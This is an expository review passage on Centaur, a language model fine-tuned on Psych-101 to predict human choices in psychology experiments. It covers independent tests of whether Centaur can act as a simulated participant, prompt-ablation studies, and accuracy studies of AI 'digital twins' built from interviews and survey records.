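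The first was the horizon task, in which people repeatedly choose between two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four choices of each game and then allows either one free choice or six. People with six choices left have good reason to try the less familiar machine, because what they learn can improve later choices, but people with only one left don't have that reason. Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points and people earned 52.78. A statistical test supported the conclusion that the averages were within 3 points of each other, which is a generous margin because the standard deviation of the human scores was 2.90. Centaur also chose the less familiar machine to explore it about as much as people did, which many language models fail to do.

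The second simulation concerns the spread of behaviour as well as the average. It used the two-step task, which psychologists designed to distinguish two ways of learning. In the classic version, a person picks one of two spaceships and looks for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally lands on the other. Suppose ship V, which usually goes to planet M, lands on planet S this time, and the person finds treasure. A model-free learner repeats whatever was followed by a reward, so it takes ship V again. A model-based learner uses a mental map of the task and switches to ship F, because F usually goes to S.

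People differ in how far they rely on model-free and model-based strategies, and according to Binz and colleagues, Centaur's simulated runs did too. Some were purely model-free, some purely model-based and others a mixture, and the distribution had two peaks. They conclude that Centaur captures both the average participant and the range of behaviour in a population. If this holds up, it is a notable success, because a simulator that played every session in the same typical way would not reproduce that range. But the evidence is a plot of the human and simulated distributions for one task, with no reported test of how closely they match. Independent tests of Centaur, such as Schröder and colleagues' reworded questions, have been less favourable.

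The third simulation used a study in which people predicted the moves of other players in four economic games. Some of those players were human and others were artificial agents with matched statistics. The participants found the humans easier to predict. Centaur, simulating a participant, was right 64 per cent of the time about humans and 35 per cent of the time about artificial agents. The low score counts in its favour because a substitute for human participants should also do worse on the tasks they find harder.

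### New experiments

Binz and colleagues also ran increasingly hard tests on experiments outside Centaur's training data. The first test kept the two-step task but replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51 on the 9,702 choices, better than both Llama and a cognitive model that combined the two ways of learning.

The second, known as Maggie's farm, extends the horizon task from two options to three. Psych-101 contains tasks with two slot machines and with four or more, but none with three. Centaur scored 0.42 on 510,154 choices, while the cognitive model scored 0.98, which is close to random guessing. Binz and colleagues had fitted the cognitive model's parameters to the two-option horizon task and applied them unchanged. Its score therefore shows that those values transferred badly, but not how well the model would do if fitted to the new task.

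The third test used questions based on the American law school admission test. Binz and colleagues had kept all studies of logical reasoning out of Psych-101, and they call this an entirely new domain. Fine-tuning improved the score from 1.92 to 1.65 over 99,204 responses. They had no cognitive model to compare with, because nothing in the training data was similar enough to fit one. The subject matter is new, but the questions come from the same 2021 study, by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, as the grammar test in Psych-101. Both tests present numbered questions with lettered answers in the same layout. Some of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with the format, or with how this study's participants tend to respond.

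Six more experiments covered moral dilemmas, economic games, everyday behaviour and several kinds of learning. Centaur had a statistically significant lead over Llama in five of them. In the sixth, which required a long sequence of decisions, the difference was not significant (p = 0.144). The researchers also trained a smaller model, Minitaur, on the same data, starting from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. It did well on experiments close to its training data but was less reliable on new ones, which suggests that part of Centaur's ability to generalise comes from the larger language model it was built on.

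Binz and colleagues also checked for contamination, using a method that flags text as possibly memorised when a model gives it suspiciously high probabilities. They found no evidence of memorisation in any experiment. Like Dillion and colleagues' check on GPT-3.5, the method detects only memorised wording. Many of the tasks are classics that textbooks and papers discuss at length, and the method would not detect what a model had learned from those discussions.

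### Response times and brain activity

Centaur was trained to predict people's responses, but its probabilities also carried information about how long people took to respond. According to Hick's law, known to psychologists since the 1950s, response time increases with uncertainty. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, −Σ p ln p, summed over the options. Two options at 50 per cent each have an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 90 to 10 has an entropy of 0.33, so people should answer faster in the second case.

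The researchers computed the entropy of each model's predictions and used it to predict nearly 4 million human response times. The regression based on Centaur accounted for 87 per cent of the variation, compared with 75 per cent for Llama and 77 per cent for the cognitive models. These percentages overstate how well all three predict response times, because the statistic used, conditional R², also counts variation that the regression attributes to differences between groups in the data, such as some people being slower than others. The figures also depend on the analysis. An earlier version, reported in the preprint, gave 58 per cent for Centaur, 40 per cent for Llama and 38 per cent for the cognitive models. Centaur was ahead in both analyses, and its lead is more informative than the percentages themselves.

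Binz and colleagues then tested whether Centaur's activations (the numbers it computes internally) could predict human brain activity. They used scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task, with cover stories that Centaur had not seen in training. They gave Centaur the same sessions as text and recorded its activations before each choice and after each result. For each person and brain region, they used two blocks of scans to fit a linear regression from the activations to the measured brain activity, then tested it on a third block.

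Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's did at every layer the researchers examined, and better than the variables of a cognitive model. The most accurate predictions were for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press the buttons. The researchers say this result may be due to Centaur's skill at predicting choices. Accurate predictions of which button someone is about to press carry information about the motor cortex, whether or not the model reached them as the person did. Centaur also did better than Llama in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex, where the original study had found signals related to reward.

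A second analysis used scans of five people, each reading 1,000 six-word sentences. Fine-tuning raised the model's correlation with activity in the brain's language areas by 0.007 when the researchers pooled all layers (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), but there was no significant increase in any single layer. The preprint presents this as a marginal increase in alignment. The Nature paper says the main aim was to show that fine-tuning had left the existing alignment intact, and the data support that conclusion better than they support an increase.

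### Using Centaur to repair a simpler model

A model with 70 billion parameters can predict a choice without explaining it. Binz and colleagues propose using its predictions to find out what a simpler, readable model is missing. The method, scientific regret minimisation, comes from earlier work by Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, and compares the two models choice by choice. A choice that neither model predicts may just be noise. If only the powerful model predicts it, there is a pattern that the simple model should capture.

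They demonstrated it on an experiment in which 73 people chose the better of two products. Four experts had rated each product 1 (positive) or 0 (negative), and participants knew that the experts were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. The original study had considered three strategies. Each gives a product a score by adding up its ratings with certain weights, and makes the product with the higher score more likely to be chosen:

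- the weighted-additive strategy uses the experts' accuracies, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6;
- equal weighting counts every expert as 1, which amounts to counting positive ratings;
- take-the-best uses 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so that the best expert who rates the products differently always decides, because each weight is larger than all the later ones together.

The researchers first gave transcripts of the experiment to DeepSeek-R1, a language model, and asked it to explain each participant's strategy. They picked one of its answers, which was that people count the positive ratings and, if the products tie, follow the best expert. This strategy combined two of the known rules. The researchers turned it into a formula, which fitted the participants' choices better than any of the three original strategies.

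The fits were compared using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is based on the log-likelihood but adds a penalty for each fitted parameter. A lower AIC is better. DeepSeek-R1's strategy had an AIC of 181.7 and Centaur had 72.5, so the strategy left a good deal of predictable behaviour unexplained.

Binz and colleagues then inspected the ten choices on which Centaur had the largest advantage. In all of them, the person had picked the product with fewer positive ratings, and a better expert had favoured it. One participant's transcript in the preprint includes a pair of this kind. Product A has a positive rating only from the best expert (1 0 0 0), and product R has positive ratings from the second and third (0 1 1 0). DeepSeek-R1's strategy picks R because it has more positive ratings. The participant chose A the first time this pair came up and R later.

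The revised model blends the two rules instead of applying them in a strict order. Its weights are σ times the take-the-best weights plus (1 − σ) times the equal weights, where σ is a number between 0 and 1 fitted to each person. For the pair above, A scores 1 and R scores 2 − 1.25σ. If σ is 0.5, R scores higher, by 1.375 to 1. If σ is 0.9, A scores higher, by 1 to 0.875. The two products tie at 0.8, and someone with a σ near that value would sometimes choose A and sometimes R. The blended model, which fits on one line, had an AIC of 71.7, level with Centaur's.

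This is the most persuasive use of Centaur in the paper, because Centaur only has to predict well enough to show where a theory falls short. Nobody has to believe that it works like a mind, and people can check the improved theory against human data. The researchers also note that the method normally needs a very large dataset from the same task to train the powerful model, which a study of 73 people could not provide.

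The demonstration is small, though, because the researchers analysed only the held-out tenth of participants, about seven people, to avoid testing Centaur on its own training data. Centaur had trained on the other participants in the same experiment, so the case study does not show how well the method would work on a new task. The researchers estimated a probability of 0.83 that the blended model was the most common of the candidate models, which is encouraging but far from conclusive.

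The blended model's better fit is good evidence that different people weigh the experts differently, but weaker evidence for their conclusion that people combine two rules of thumb instead of following a weighted-additive strategy. The blended model is itself a weighted sum of the ratings, with weights of 1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ. It differs from the original weighted-additive strategy mainly in letting the weights vary from person to person.

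### Proposed uses and admitted limits

Binz and colleagues suggest that researchers could try out experiments on Centaur before running them on people, for example to find the design that produces the largest effect or to estimate how many participants they need. The published tests support this only indirectly, because they measure how well Centaur predicts single choices, not experimental effects. The team also hopes to study Centaur's internal workings for ideas about human thinking, and to train other kinds of neural network on Psych-101 to see which best accounts for the data. They ultimately want a unified theory of cognition and see Centaur as a first step towards one. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to that view.

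Centaur's developers acknowledge that most participants in Psych-101 come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) populations, although the collection includes some cross-cultural studies. They also acknowledge that most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making. They still want to add areas such as social psychology, economic games and the psychology of language.

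Psych-101 also has little information about how individuals differ. Binz and colleagues would like future prompts to include each participant's age, personality traits and socioeconomic status. For now, almost all the information Centaur has about a participant comes from that person's earlier choices. Silicon samples built from persona prompts don't include such choices, and no published test shows that Centaur could simulate a 67-year-old from Ohio better than an ordinary language model can.

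Centaur can simulate only experiments that can be described in words. This excludes tasks that depend on seeing fine detail, hearing or moving, though the researchers want to add other kinds of data in future. On the project page for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, they advise users to phrase choices as button presses where possible, because most of the training experiments do. According to the preprint, Centaur took around 30 minutes to simulate one session of the two-step task, which the average human participant finishes in about 20.

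## Whether Centaur can act as a participant

To replace a participant, Centaur has to make every choice in a session itself. Binz and colleagues tested this on three tasks and concluded that Centaur "can generate meaningful open-loop behaviour". Later tests have had less favourable results. Critics have also asked whether Centaur uses information about the task at all, or mostly extrapolates from a person's habits.

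### Predicting a choice and producing a session

In a reversal learning task, a person chooses 100 times between two slot machines. Machine 1 pays out 80 per cent of the time and machine 2 pays out 20 per cent, until the experimenter swaps the rates without warning after trial 50. People usually move to the other machine within several trials.

A rule that uses no information about rewards could predict, with a probability of 0.91, that each choice will repeat the last one. If 90 of the person's 99 later choices do repeat the one before, the rule's negative log-likelihood is about 0.30 per choice, far better than the 0.69 of random guessing. When the person switches from machine 1 to machine 2, the rule gets that one choice wrong. From the next trial it predicts machine 2, because the switch is now in the record.

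The rule predicts an adaptive person's choices well, but it never adapts when it plays the game itself, because there are no human choices to correct it. It starts on a random machine and mostly stays there, whatever the machine pays. Averaged over many runs, it picks machine 1 half of the time both before and after the swap.

### Three tests of Centaur on its own

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used this distinction in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* to test Centaur as a participant simulator rather than as a theory of the mind. The program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. The researchers argue that a participant simulator can likewise be useful without explaining the mind, as long as it behaves as people do.

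The first of their three tasks was reversal learning, and it involved no human data. The benchmark was 32 sessions that they generated with the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of learning from reward. It keeps a value V for each machine and updates the chosen machine's value after every trial:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate. They set α to 0.5 and started both values at 0.5, so a reward of 1 raises V to 0.75. With their other settings, the model is then 65 per cent likely to choose that machine again.

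Centaur predicted these sessions better than the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, but Llama did better when the models played alone, moving from machine 1 to machine 2 much as the learning model had. Centaur's reversal was weak and varied greatly between runs. In some runs it settled on one machine after a few trials and never switched. In others it picked machine 1 between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, as if choosing at random.

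This result is limited because the benchmark is artificial. All 32 sessions came from the same settings, whereas real people learn at different speeds, and some may also fail to reverse. Without human sessions, we can't tell whether Centaur gets stuck more often than people do. Still, a simulator that often misses the swap is of little use for studying how people respond to it.

The second task, the horizon task, was in Centaur's training data. Namazova and colleagues had records of 31 people from the original 2014 study. People pick the better machine less often on their first free choice when they have six choices ahead of them than when they have only one, because they are still exploring. This difference is called the horizon effect. Over the six choices, they pick the better machine more and more often. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the Rescorla–Wagner model, though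 this comparison used only six held-out people. When Centaur played alone, it showed no horizon effect and no comparable improvement over the six choices.

This seems to contradict the published result that Centaur earned about as many points as people on the same task. Both can be true, because average reward does not show when the good choices were made. Suppose the better machine gives 60 points on average and the other gives 50. A person who picks the better one on 60, 70, 75, 80, 82 and 83 per cent of occasions over six choices averages 75 per cent and earns 57.5 points per choice. A simulator that picks it 75 per cent of the time throughout earns the same, but it has not moved from exploring to exploiting. If it also picks the better machine 75 per cent of the time when it has only one choice, it has no horizon effect either.

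Binz and colleagues allowed a 3-point margin in their comparison, which could hide large differences in how often the better machine is chosen. If one machine gives 10 points more than the other, choosing it 75 per cent of the time earns only 3 points more on average than choosing it 45 per cent of the time. They also found human-like levels of exploration, but a simulator could choose the unfamiliar machine as often as people do overall and still explore just as much when it has no later choices in which to use what it learns.

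The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in the training data. The participant matches each card to one of four key cards by colour, shape or number, without being told which rule applies. A card with one blue cross, for example, matches the key card with four blue balls by colour and the one with three yellow crosses by shape. The only feedback is "REPEAT" or "SWITCH", and the rule changes from time to time. People sometimes stick to a rule after being told to switch (a perseveration error) or drop a rule that was working (a set-loss error).

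Centaur made substantially more errors of both kinds than people did. A four-parameter cognitive model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and also behaved more like them when it played alone. It represents how much attention a person gives to each rule. If each rule starts with a third of the attention, a "SWITCH" after sorting by colour cuts attention to colour to 11 per cent. A "REPEAT" after then sorting by shape raises attention to shape to 98 per cent. The model still sorts the next card by shape only 78 per cent of the time, so it makes set-loss errors as people do.

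The cognitive model had an advantage in this comparison because Namazova and colleagues had fitted it to 80 per cent of the 375 participants in the same dataset and tested it on the rest, whereas Centaur had never seen the task. In the published test on Maggie's farm, Centaur had the advantage. But a researcher planning a new experiment would also have only a description of the task and no data, so Centaur's errors here are the ones that researcher would get.

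In another respect, the prediction scores in this study are too favorable to Centaur. Namazova and colleagues followed the original evaluation in fitting each cognitive model with one set of parameters for everybody, but they note that researchers usually fit a model to each person and test it on that person's remaining trials.

Three tasks and a few dozen sessions are too few to show how often Centaur fails. It has had at least one success. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, which criticizes the theoretical claims made about Centaur, describes its solo runs on the two-step task as reproducing the human distribution of learning strategies. But two of the three tasks here were close to Centaur's training data, and in both it failed to produce the pattern that psychologists had designed the task to measure.

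### Does Centaur need to know the task?

Human choices depend on earlier choices in ways that have little to do with the task. People repeat their last choice, alternate between options, or favour one key. A model could learn these habits and predict well without using anything the participant saw. Xie and Zhu argued that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from such sequential patterns (*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, 2025).

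Xie and Zhu tested this by removing the task from the prompt. In one experiment, people had used several cues to judge items on a nine-point scale. Xie and Zhu deleted the cues, leaving only a short statement of the possible answers and the sequence of numbers each person gave. Centaur still outperformed cognitive models. In other tests, they kept the task but removed the earlier choices, so Centaur had to predict each trial in isolation, and it did worse than the cognitive models.

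Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had the largest published advantage and changed the prompt in three ways:

- with the instructions removed but the record of trials intact, Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks;
- with only the choices left, it beat them on two of the four;
- with the instructions replaced by an order always to answer J, it again beat them on all four, when a model that obeyed would have predicted J every time.

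They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions. However, on every task Centaur predicted significantly better with the full prompt than under any of the three changes, so it was using some of the information those changes removed.

The misleading instruction is also weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur predicts which key a particular person will press. If the text tells the person to press J and then shows dozens of trials in which they pressed other keys, the sensible prediction is that they will keep ignoring the instruction. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) similarly describes Centaur as reading a story about a participant and predicting how it continues, rather than taking part in the experiment. On that view, Centaur should disregard an instruction that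 the character disregards, but this is still a problem for anyone who wants a simulated participant to follow new instructions.

### Removing the prompt piece by piece

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a much broader version of these tests. They used Centaur's method to fine-tune fourteen smaller open models from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and OLMo families on Psych-101. They divided each prompt into instructions, stimuli (what the participant saw), feedback and earlier choices, and measured the effect of removing these parts.

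Their main innovation was to mask content while keeping the layout, so that "You press F and get 91 points" becomes "You press F and get some points". If a model relies only on the text's repeating pattern and the sequence of choices, masking should barely worsen its predictions. The table gives negative log-likelihoods (lower is better) for the original Centaur on six of the experiments.

| Experiment | Random guessing | Full prompt | No instructions | Content masked | Choices only | Cognitive model |
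|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between products with expert ratings | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Judging items from several cues | 2.20 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.92 |
| Turning over cards until a loss or a decision to stop | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| A large set of gambles (choices13k) | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Iowa gambling task | 1.39 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.16 |
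| Two-step task (2016 version) | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 0.60 |

In the product task, Centaur predicts almost perfectly with the full prompt but no better than chance without the ratings, so its success there cannot come from habit. In the card-turning task, it predicts almost as well when everything except the past choices is removed from the prompt. People in that task press the same key repeatedly until they stop, so most of what they will do can be predicted from their past choices.

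To combine the experiments, Oh and Gobet calculated how much of a model's improvement over random guessing survived each change:

R = (chance score − score with the changed prompt) / (chance score − score with the full prompt)

R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model falls back to chance. With choices only, R in the card-turning task is (0.69 − 0.29) / (0.69 − 0.21), or about 0.83. Across 27 experiments and eight of the smaller models, average R fell to 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 with content masked and −0.26 with choices only. Each drop was statistically significant. Masking the content caused 75.7 per cent of the total loss, while removing the instructions caused only 12.5 per cent.

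The abstract describes this as the destruction of 75.7 per cent of learned information, which overstates what happens in a typical experiment. A handful of tasks pull the averages below zero, and at least part of that effect is an artefact. In the two-step task, each trial offers one of two pairs of spaceships, so a person guessing between the two ships scores 0.69. Masking hides which pair is on offer, so a guesser has four possible keys and scores 1.39. Centaur does better than that, at 1.18, but the formula still compares its score with 0.69 and returns an R of about −2.3.

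The median experiment gives a better idea of what information Centaur uses. Median R, calculated from the scores Oh and Gobet list for Centaur itself, is about 0.48 with content masked and about 0.24 with choices only. In the typical experiment, the model therefore loses about half of its predictive information when its input omits what the participant saw, and about three quarters when its input contains only the choices.

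The same scores explain the earlier critics' findings. Given only past choices, Centaur still beats the published cognitive model in 8 of the 28 experiments that have one. In most of these eight, as on choices13k, the cognitive model is weak enough that a model that has learned only people's habits can easily beat it. Beating a cognitive model without seeing the task may therefore reflect that model's weakness as much as Centaur's ability.

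Instructions seem to matter little mainly because the trials repeat the same information. For example, a record of someone categorising a white triangle and then learning the correct category is enough to show what the task is. In the Iowa gambling task, however, where people draw from four decks of cards, Centaur predicted worse when only the instructions were removed (1.08) than when most of the trial content was masked as well (0.97). Three other experiments showed similar reversals in the smaller models. Oh and Gobet suggest that a model may misinterpret detailed trials without instructions, or treat a placeholder such as "some points" as a real value.

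They also tested whether the order of earlier trials affects the models' predictions only when it should. In the odd-one-out task, each set of three objects is independent of the last, and shuffling the earlier trials barely changed the predictions. In a task with sooner and later rewards, each offer depends on the previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. A model that had learned the structure of both tasks would show this pattern. But a model that ignored the earlier trials in the odd-one-out task would also be unaffected by their order, and they tested only one experiment of each kind.

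Together, these studies rule out the strong form of the shortcut hypothesis, in which Centaur needs only earlier choices. They support a weaker form, in which past choices provide much of its accuracy in many experiments and most of it in a few. None of the prompt tests had a model play alone, so they don't explain the failures that Namazova and colleagues found. One plausible cause is that the model relies on past choices, which works well when a person made them but compounds the model's errors when it made them itself. A researcher could test this by checking whether the runs that get stuck are those in which the model happened to repeat itself early on.

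### What a small model can match

Oh and Gobet also tested whether Centaur needs its 70 billion parameters, using models with between 135 million and 14 billion. They re-ran Centaur on the original test and got nearly the published scores, which independently confirms that result. On new participants in familiar experiments, several of their models matched Centaur. Models could be smaller when they had larger adapters, the added grids of numbers that fine-tuning adjusts. At Centaur's adapter rank of 8, models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were enough to match it, while at rank 32 a model with 600 million was enough.

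Fine-tuning mattered far more than model size. It improved the eight models in the main comparison by 0.188 on average, while the largest fine-tuned Qwen model was only 0.019 better than the smallest. The kind of training data also mattered. Socrates, which Kolluri and colleagues had trained on survey experiments, did worse than ordinary language models at predicting these sequences of choices, so learning how groups answer surveys does not teach a model to predict one person's choices throughout a task.

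The eight models differed more on unseen experiments. Their scores ranged from 0.509 to 0.537 on Psych-101, but from 0.788 to 1.033 on 18 experiments from its successor, Psych-201, where larger models did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on these unseen experiments, whereas all fourteen did on familiar ones. Good scores on new participants in familiar experiments are therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on a new experiment, where a substitute participant would be most valuable.

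Oh and Gobet see these models as estimates of the noise ceiling, which can show psychologists where a theory has room to improve, as Centaur did with the expert ratings. They do not regard the models as theories of the mind, because the models specify no mechanism.

This is a sensible use, and it doesn't require the model to complete experiments on its own. But a language model's score gives only a lower bound on how predictable behaviour is, because a better model might predict more of it. The narrow band of scores on Psych-101 may reflect a real limit on how predictable human behaviour is, or only the limit of what this kind of training can extract. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that they cannot tell which, and they trust the estimates only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101.

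### Putting an imperfect participant to work

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, September 2026) is the closest thing to a reply from Centaur's developers. The team includes several of the researchers who built Centaur and one who helped write the critique by Namazova and colleagues. The team acknowledges that Centaur diverges from people in places, but argues that this is acceptable for some uses.

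Jagadish and colleagues used Centaur in a search for theories of how people choose between products. Their system, AutoCog, uses language-model agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents start with two theories, design experiments for which the theories predict different results, and run them on 25 participants simulated by Centaur. They keep whichever theory fits the responses better and rewrite the other. After 25 rounds and 50 experiments, the system had produced two new theories, which the researchers then tested on ten human experiments that were not used in the search.

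For each pair of products, a theory predicts the share of people who will choose the second one. The better of the new theories had a mean squared error of 0.021, or a typical error of about 14 percentage points. The starting theories, take-the-best and tallying (which counts the ratings on which each product scores higher), had typical errors of about 33 and 40 points. Theories that AutoCog had developed from human responses did slightly better than the new ones, at 13 points, but they were built from those same ten experiments.

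Jagadish and colleagues argue that the search succeeded because it only requires Centaur's responses to favour the theory that fits people better. Suppose one theory predicts that 80 per cent of people will choose a product and another predicts 40 per cent. If the true figure is 75 per cent and Centaur's is 65, Centaur's figure still favours the right theory, but a researcher using it to estimate the share itself would be 10 points out.

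They also chose a task that avoids Centaur's known weaknesses. It closely resembles one in the training data, and it doesn't involve the reversals and exploration that Centaur handled poorly, because participants get no feedback and no trial depends on an earlier one. The starting theories were also easy to beat, since both ignore the size of the differences between ratings. Because the study compares Centaur only with people as a source of responses, it can't show how much of the improvement came from Centaur and how much from Gemini's existing knowledge of the psychology of choice.

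They therefore suggest using Centaur only for early rounds, while the competing theories still make clearly different predictions and the experiments stay close to its training data. Once either condition fails, they recommend switching to human participants.

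## Copies of particular individuals

Centaur predicted people's choices best when it was given their earlier choices in the same task. Digital twins extend this idea across tasks by using a person's interview or earlier survey answers to predict their answers on other subjects. A demographic persona prompt can't predict individuals well, because two 67-year-old Republican women from Ohio get the same prompt even if they disagree about almost everything.

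### Building a twin

Researchers create most twins without fine-tuning, by prompting a language model with the person's record and the new questions. To test a twin, they compare its answers with real answers that they held back from the prompt or collected from the person later.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) built its records from interviews with 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours. It asked for their life story, then about family, neighbourhood, daily routine, dealings with the police and political views, and chose follow-up questions based on the answers. The interviews averaged 6,491 words.

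*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), from a group at Columbia University, describes a public dataset of questionnaire answers from 2,058 Americans. Participants spent an average of 2.42 hours answering 500 questions over four waves. More than half the questions come from personality tests. The rest cover demographics, cognitive abilities, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biases, and prices.

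Some researchers use only part of a person's record. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), Jia, Sharma and colleagues had a model write a short profile of each respondent, then added only the earlier answers most closely related to the new questions. Even a complete record leaves things out, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin a "lossy representation" of a person.

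### Accuracy relative to people's own consistency

Park and colleagues' participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. When they answered the same questions two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time. It would be unfair to expect a twin to match people's answers much more often than they do themselves, so researchers often report a normalised accuracy:

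normalised accuracy = share of answers the twin gets right / share of answers the person repeats

The table shows results from a November 2026 revision of the study, in which Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, answered for every participant. The last column is each accuracy divided by 79.5 per cent.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 |
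| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 1.00 |

The model never saw the answer it was predicting, and the researchers dropped 27 questions that closely resembled ones in the interview.

Twins built from interviews reach a normalised accuracy of 0.87, but demographics alone reach 0.76, so the share of the remaining gap that the interview closes is more informative. Demographic twins fall 19.1 points short of people's own consistency. The interview recovers 9.0 of those points, a little under half, and the interview and survey answers together recover 12.4, about two thirds.

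Normalised accuracy can exceed 1. Suppose someone has no settled view on a question and says yes at random 80 per cent of the time. She gives the same answer on two occasions with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A twin that always predicts yes is right 80 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18.

Interviews help partly because they contain some of the answers. Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check the transcripts of 200 participants against the survey. The transcript stated the answer to 10.5 per cent of a person's questions and stated or implied it for 41.4 per cent. An implied answer might come, for example, from a participant who has been on disability for 17 years and so is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. The transcripts stated or implied the answers to 70 per cent of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26 per cent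 of those about political attitudes and votes. Where the transcript gave no clear basis for an answer, interview twins were still 5 points more accurate than demographic ones, so they also use subtler information.

The participants also played five economic games for real money, making decisions such as how much to share with another player. The interviews did not help predict these decisions. No participant said in the interview how they would play, and Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5 per cent of cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview twins' choices were off by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.27 for the demographic twins. Predicting the average choice for everyone would also have given an average error of 0.28.

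### New questions for the same people

The first results from Twin-2K-500 were similar to those from the interviews, with an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 after normalisation. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, thought this test too limited because it did not compare the twins with ones based only on a person's demographics. They also worried that the test relied on well-known surveys and experiments that the models could have read about in training. They had the same concern about the original version of Park and colleagues' study, which used GPT-4o and reported a normalised accuracy of 0.85.

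Peng, Toubia and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article on social media. For each person, the team gave GPT-4.1 the full record of earlier answers, about 128,000 characters, and then asked it the same new questions.

The researchers calculated accuracy from the distance between a person's answer and their twin's. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of six possible steps and scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers across participants. This shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

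| Source of the predictions | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with the full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 means the twins were off by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Adding hundreds of answers to the 14 demographic facts improved accuracy by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant. Correlation improved more, but to 0.197, which means the twins' answers account for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The correlation is above zero even without personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question.

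The full-record twins' answers were also closer to those of the demographic twins (an average distance of 0.132 of the scale) and the model with no personal information (0.175) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographic stereotypes. Smith reports a related problem in Pew's synthetic surveys, which exaggerated differences between demographic groups.

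Other set-ups did little better. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. The highest correlation was 0.232, from the ordinary GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0. They also built twins on Centaur, which did worse than those built on GPT. They suggest that Centaur's Llama base model, their prompt format or the unfamiliar questions may explain this.

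*Science Advances* published the study in 2026. The news release in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the same main result, that the twins were only slightly more accurate than a generic persona. Gupta (2026) almost certainly covered the same study for Science News that September, in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

### Why accuracy and correlation disagree

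If 80 out of 100 people answer yes to a question, twins that always answer yes are right 80 per cent of the time, but you can't tell from their answers who said no. Because the twins' answers never vary, their correlation with the people's answers is undefined, and Peng and colleagues count it as zero.

Now suppose a second set of twins correctly identifies 15 of the 20 people who said no, but also answers no for 20 of the 80 who said yes. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, lower than the first set's, yet its correlation with the real answers is 0.42. A campaign looking for opponents to persuade would find the second set far more useful, because 15 of the 35 people for whom the twins answer no are opponents, compared with 20 in 100 in the whole group.

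The same thing happens with ratings. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full-record twins might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of twins are off by one point per person, but only the full-record twins put the two people in the right order. In the real data for this question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

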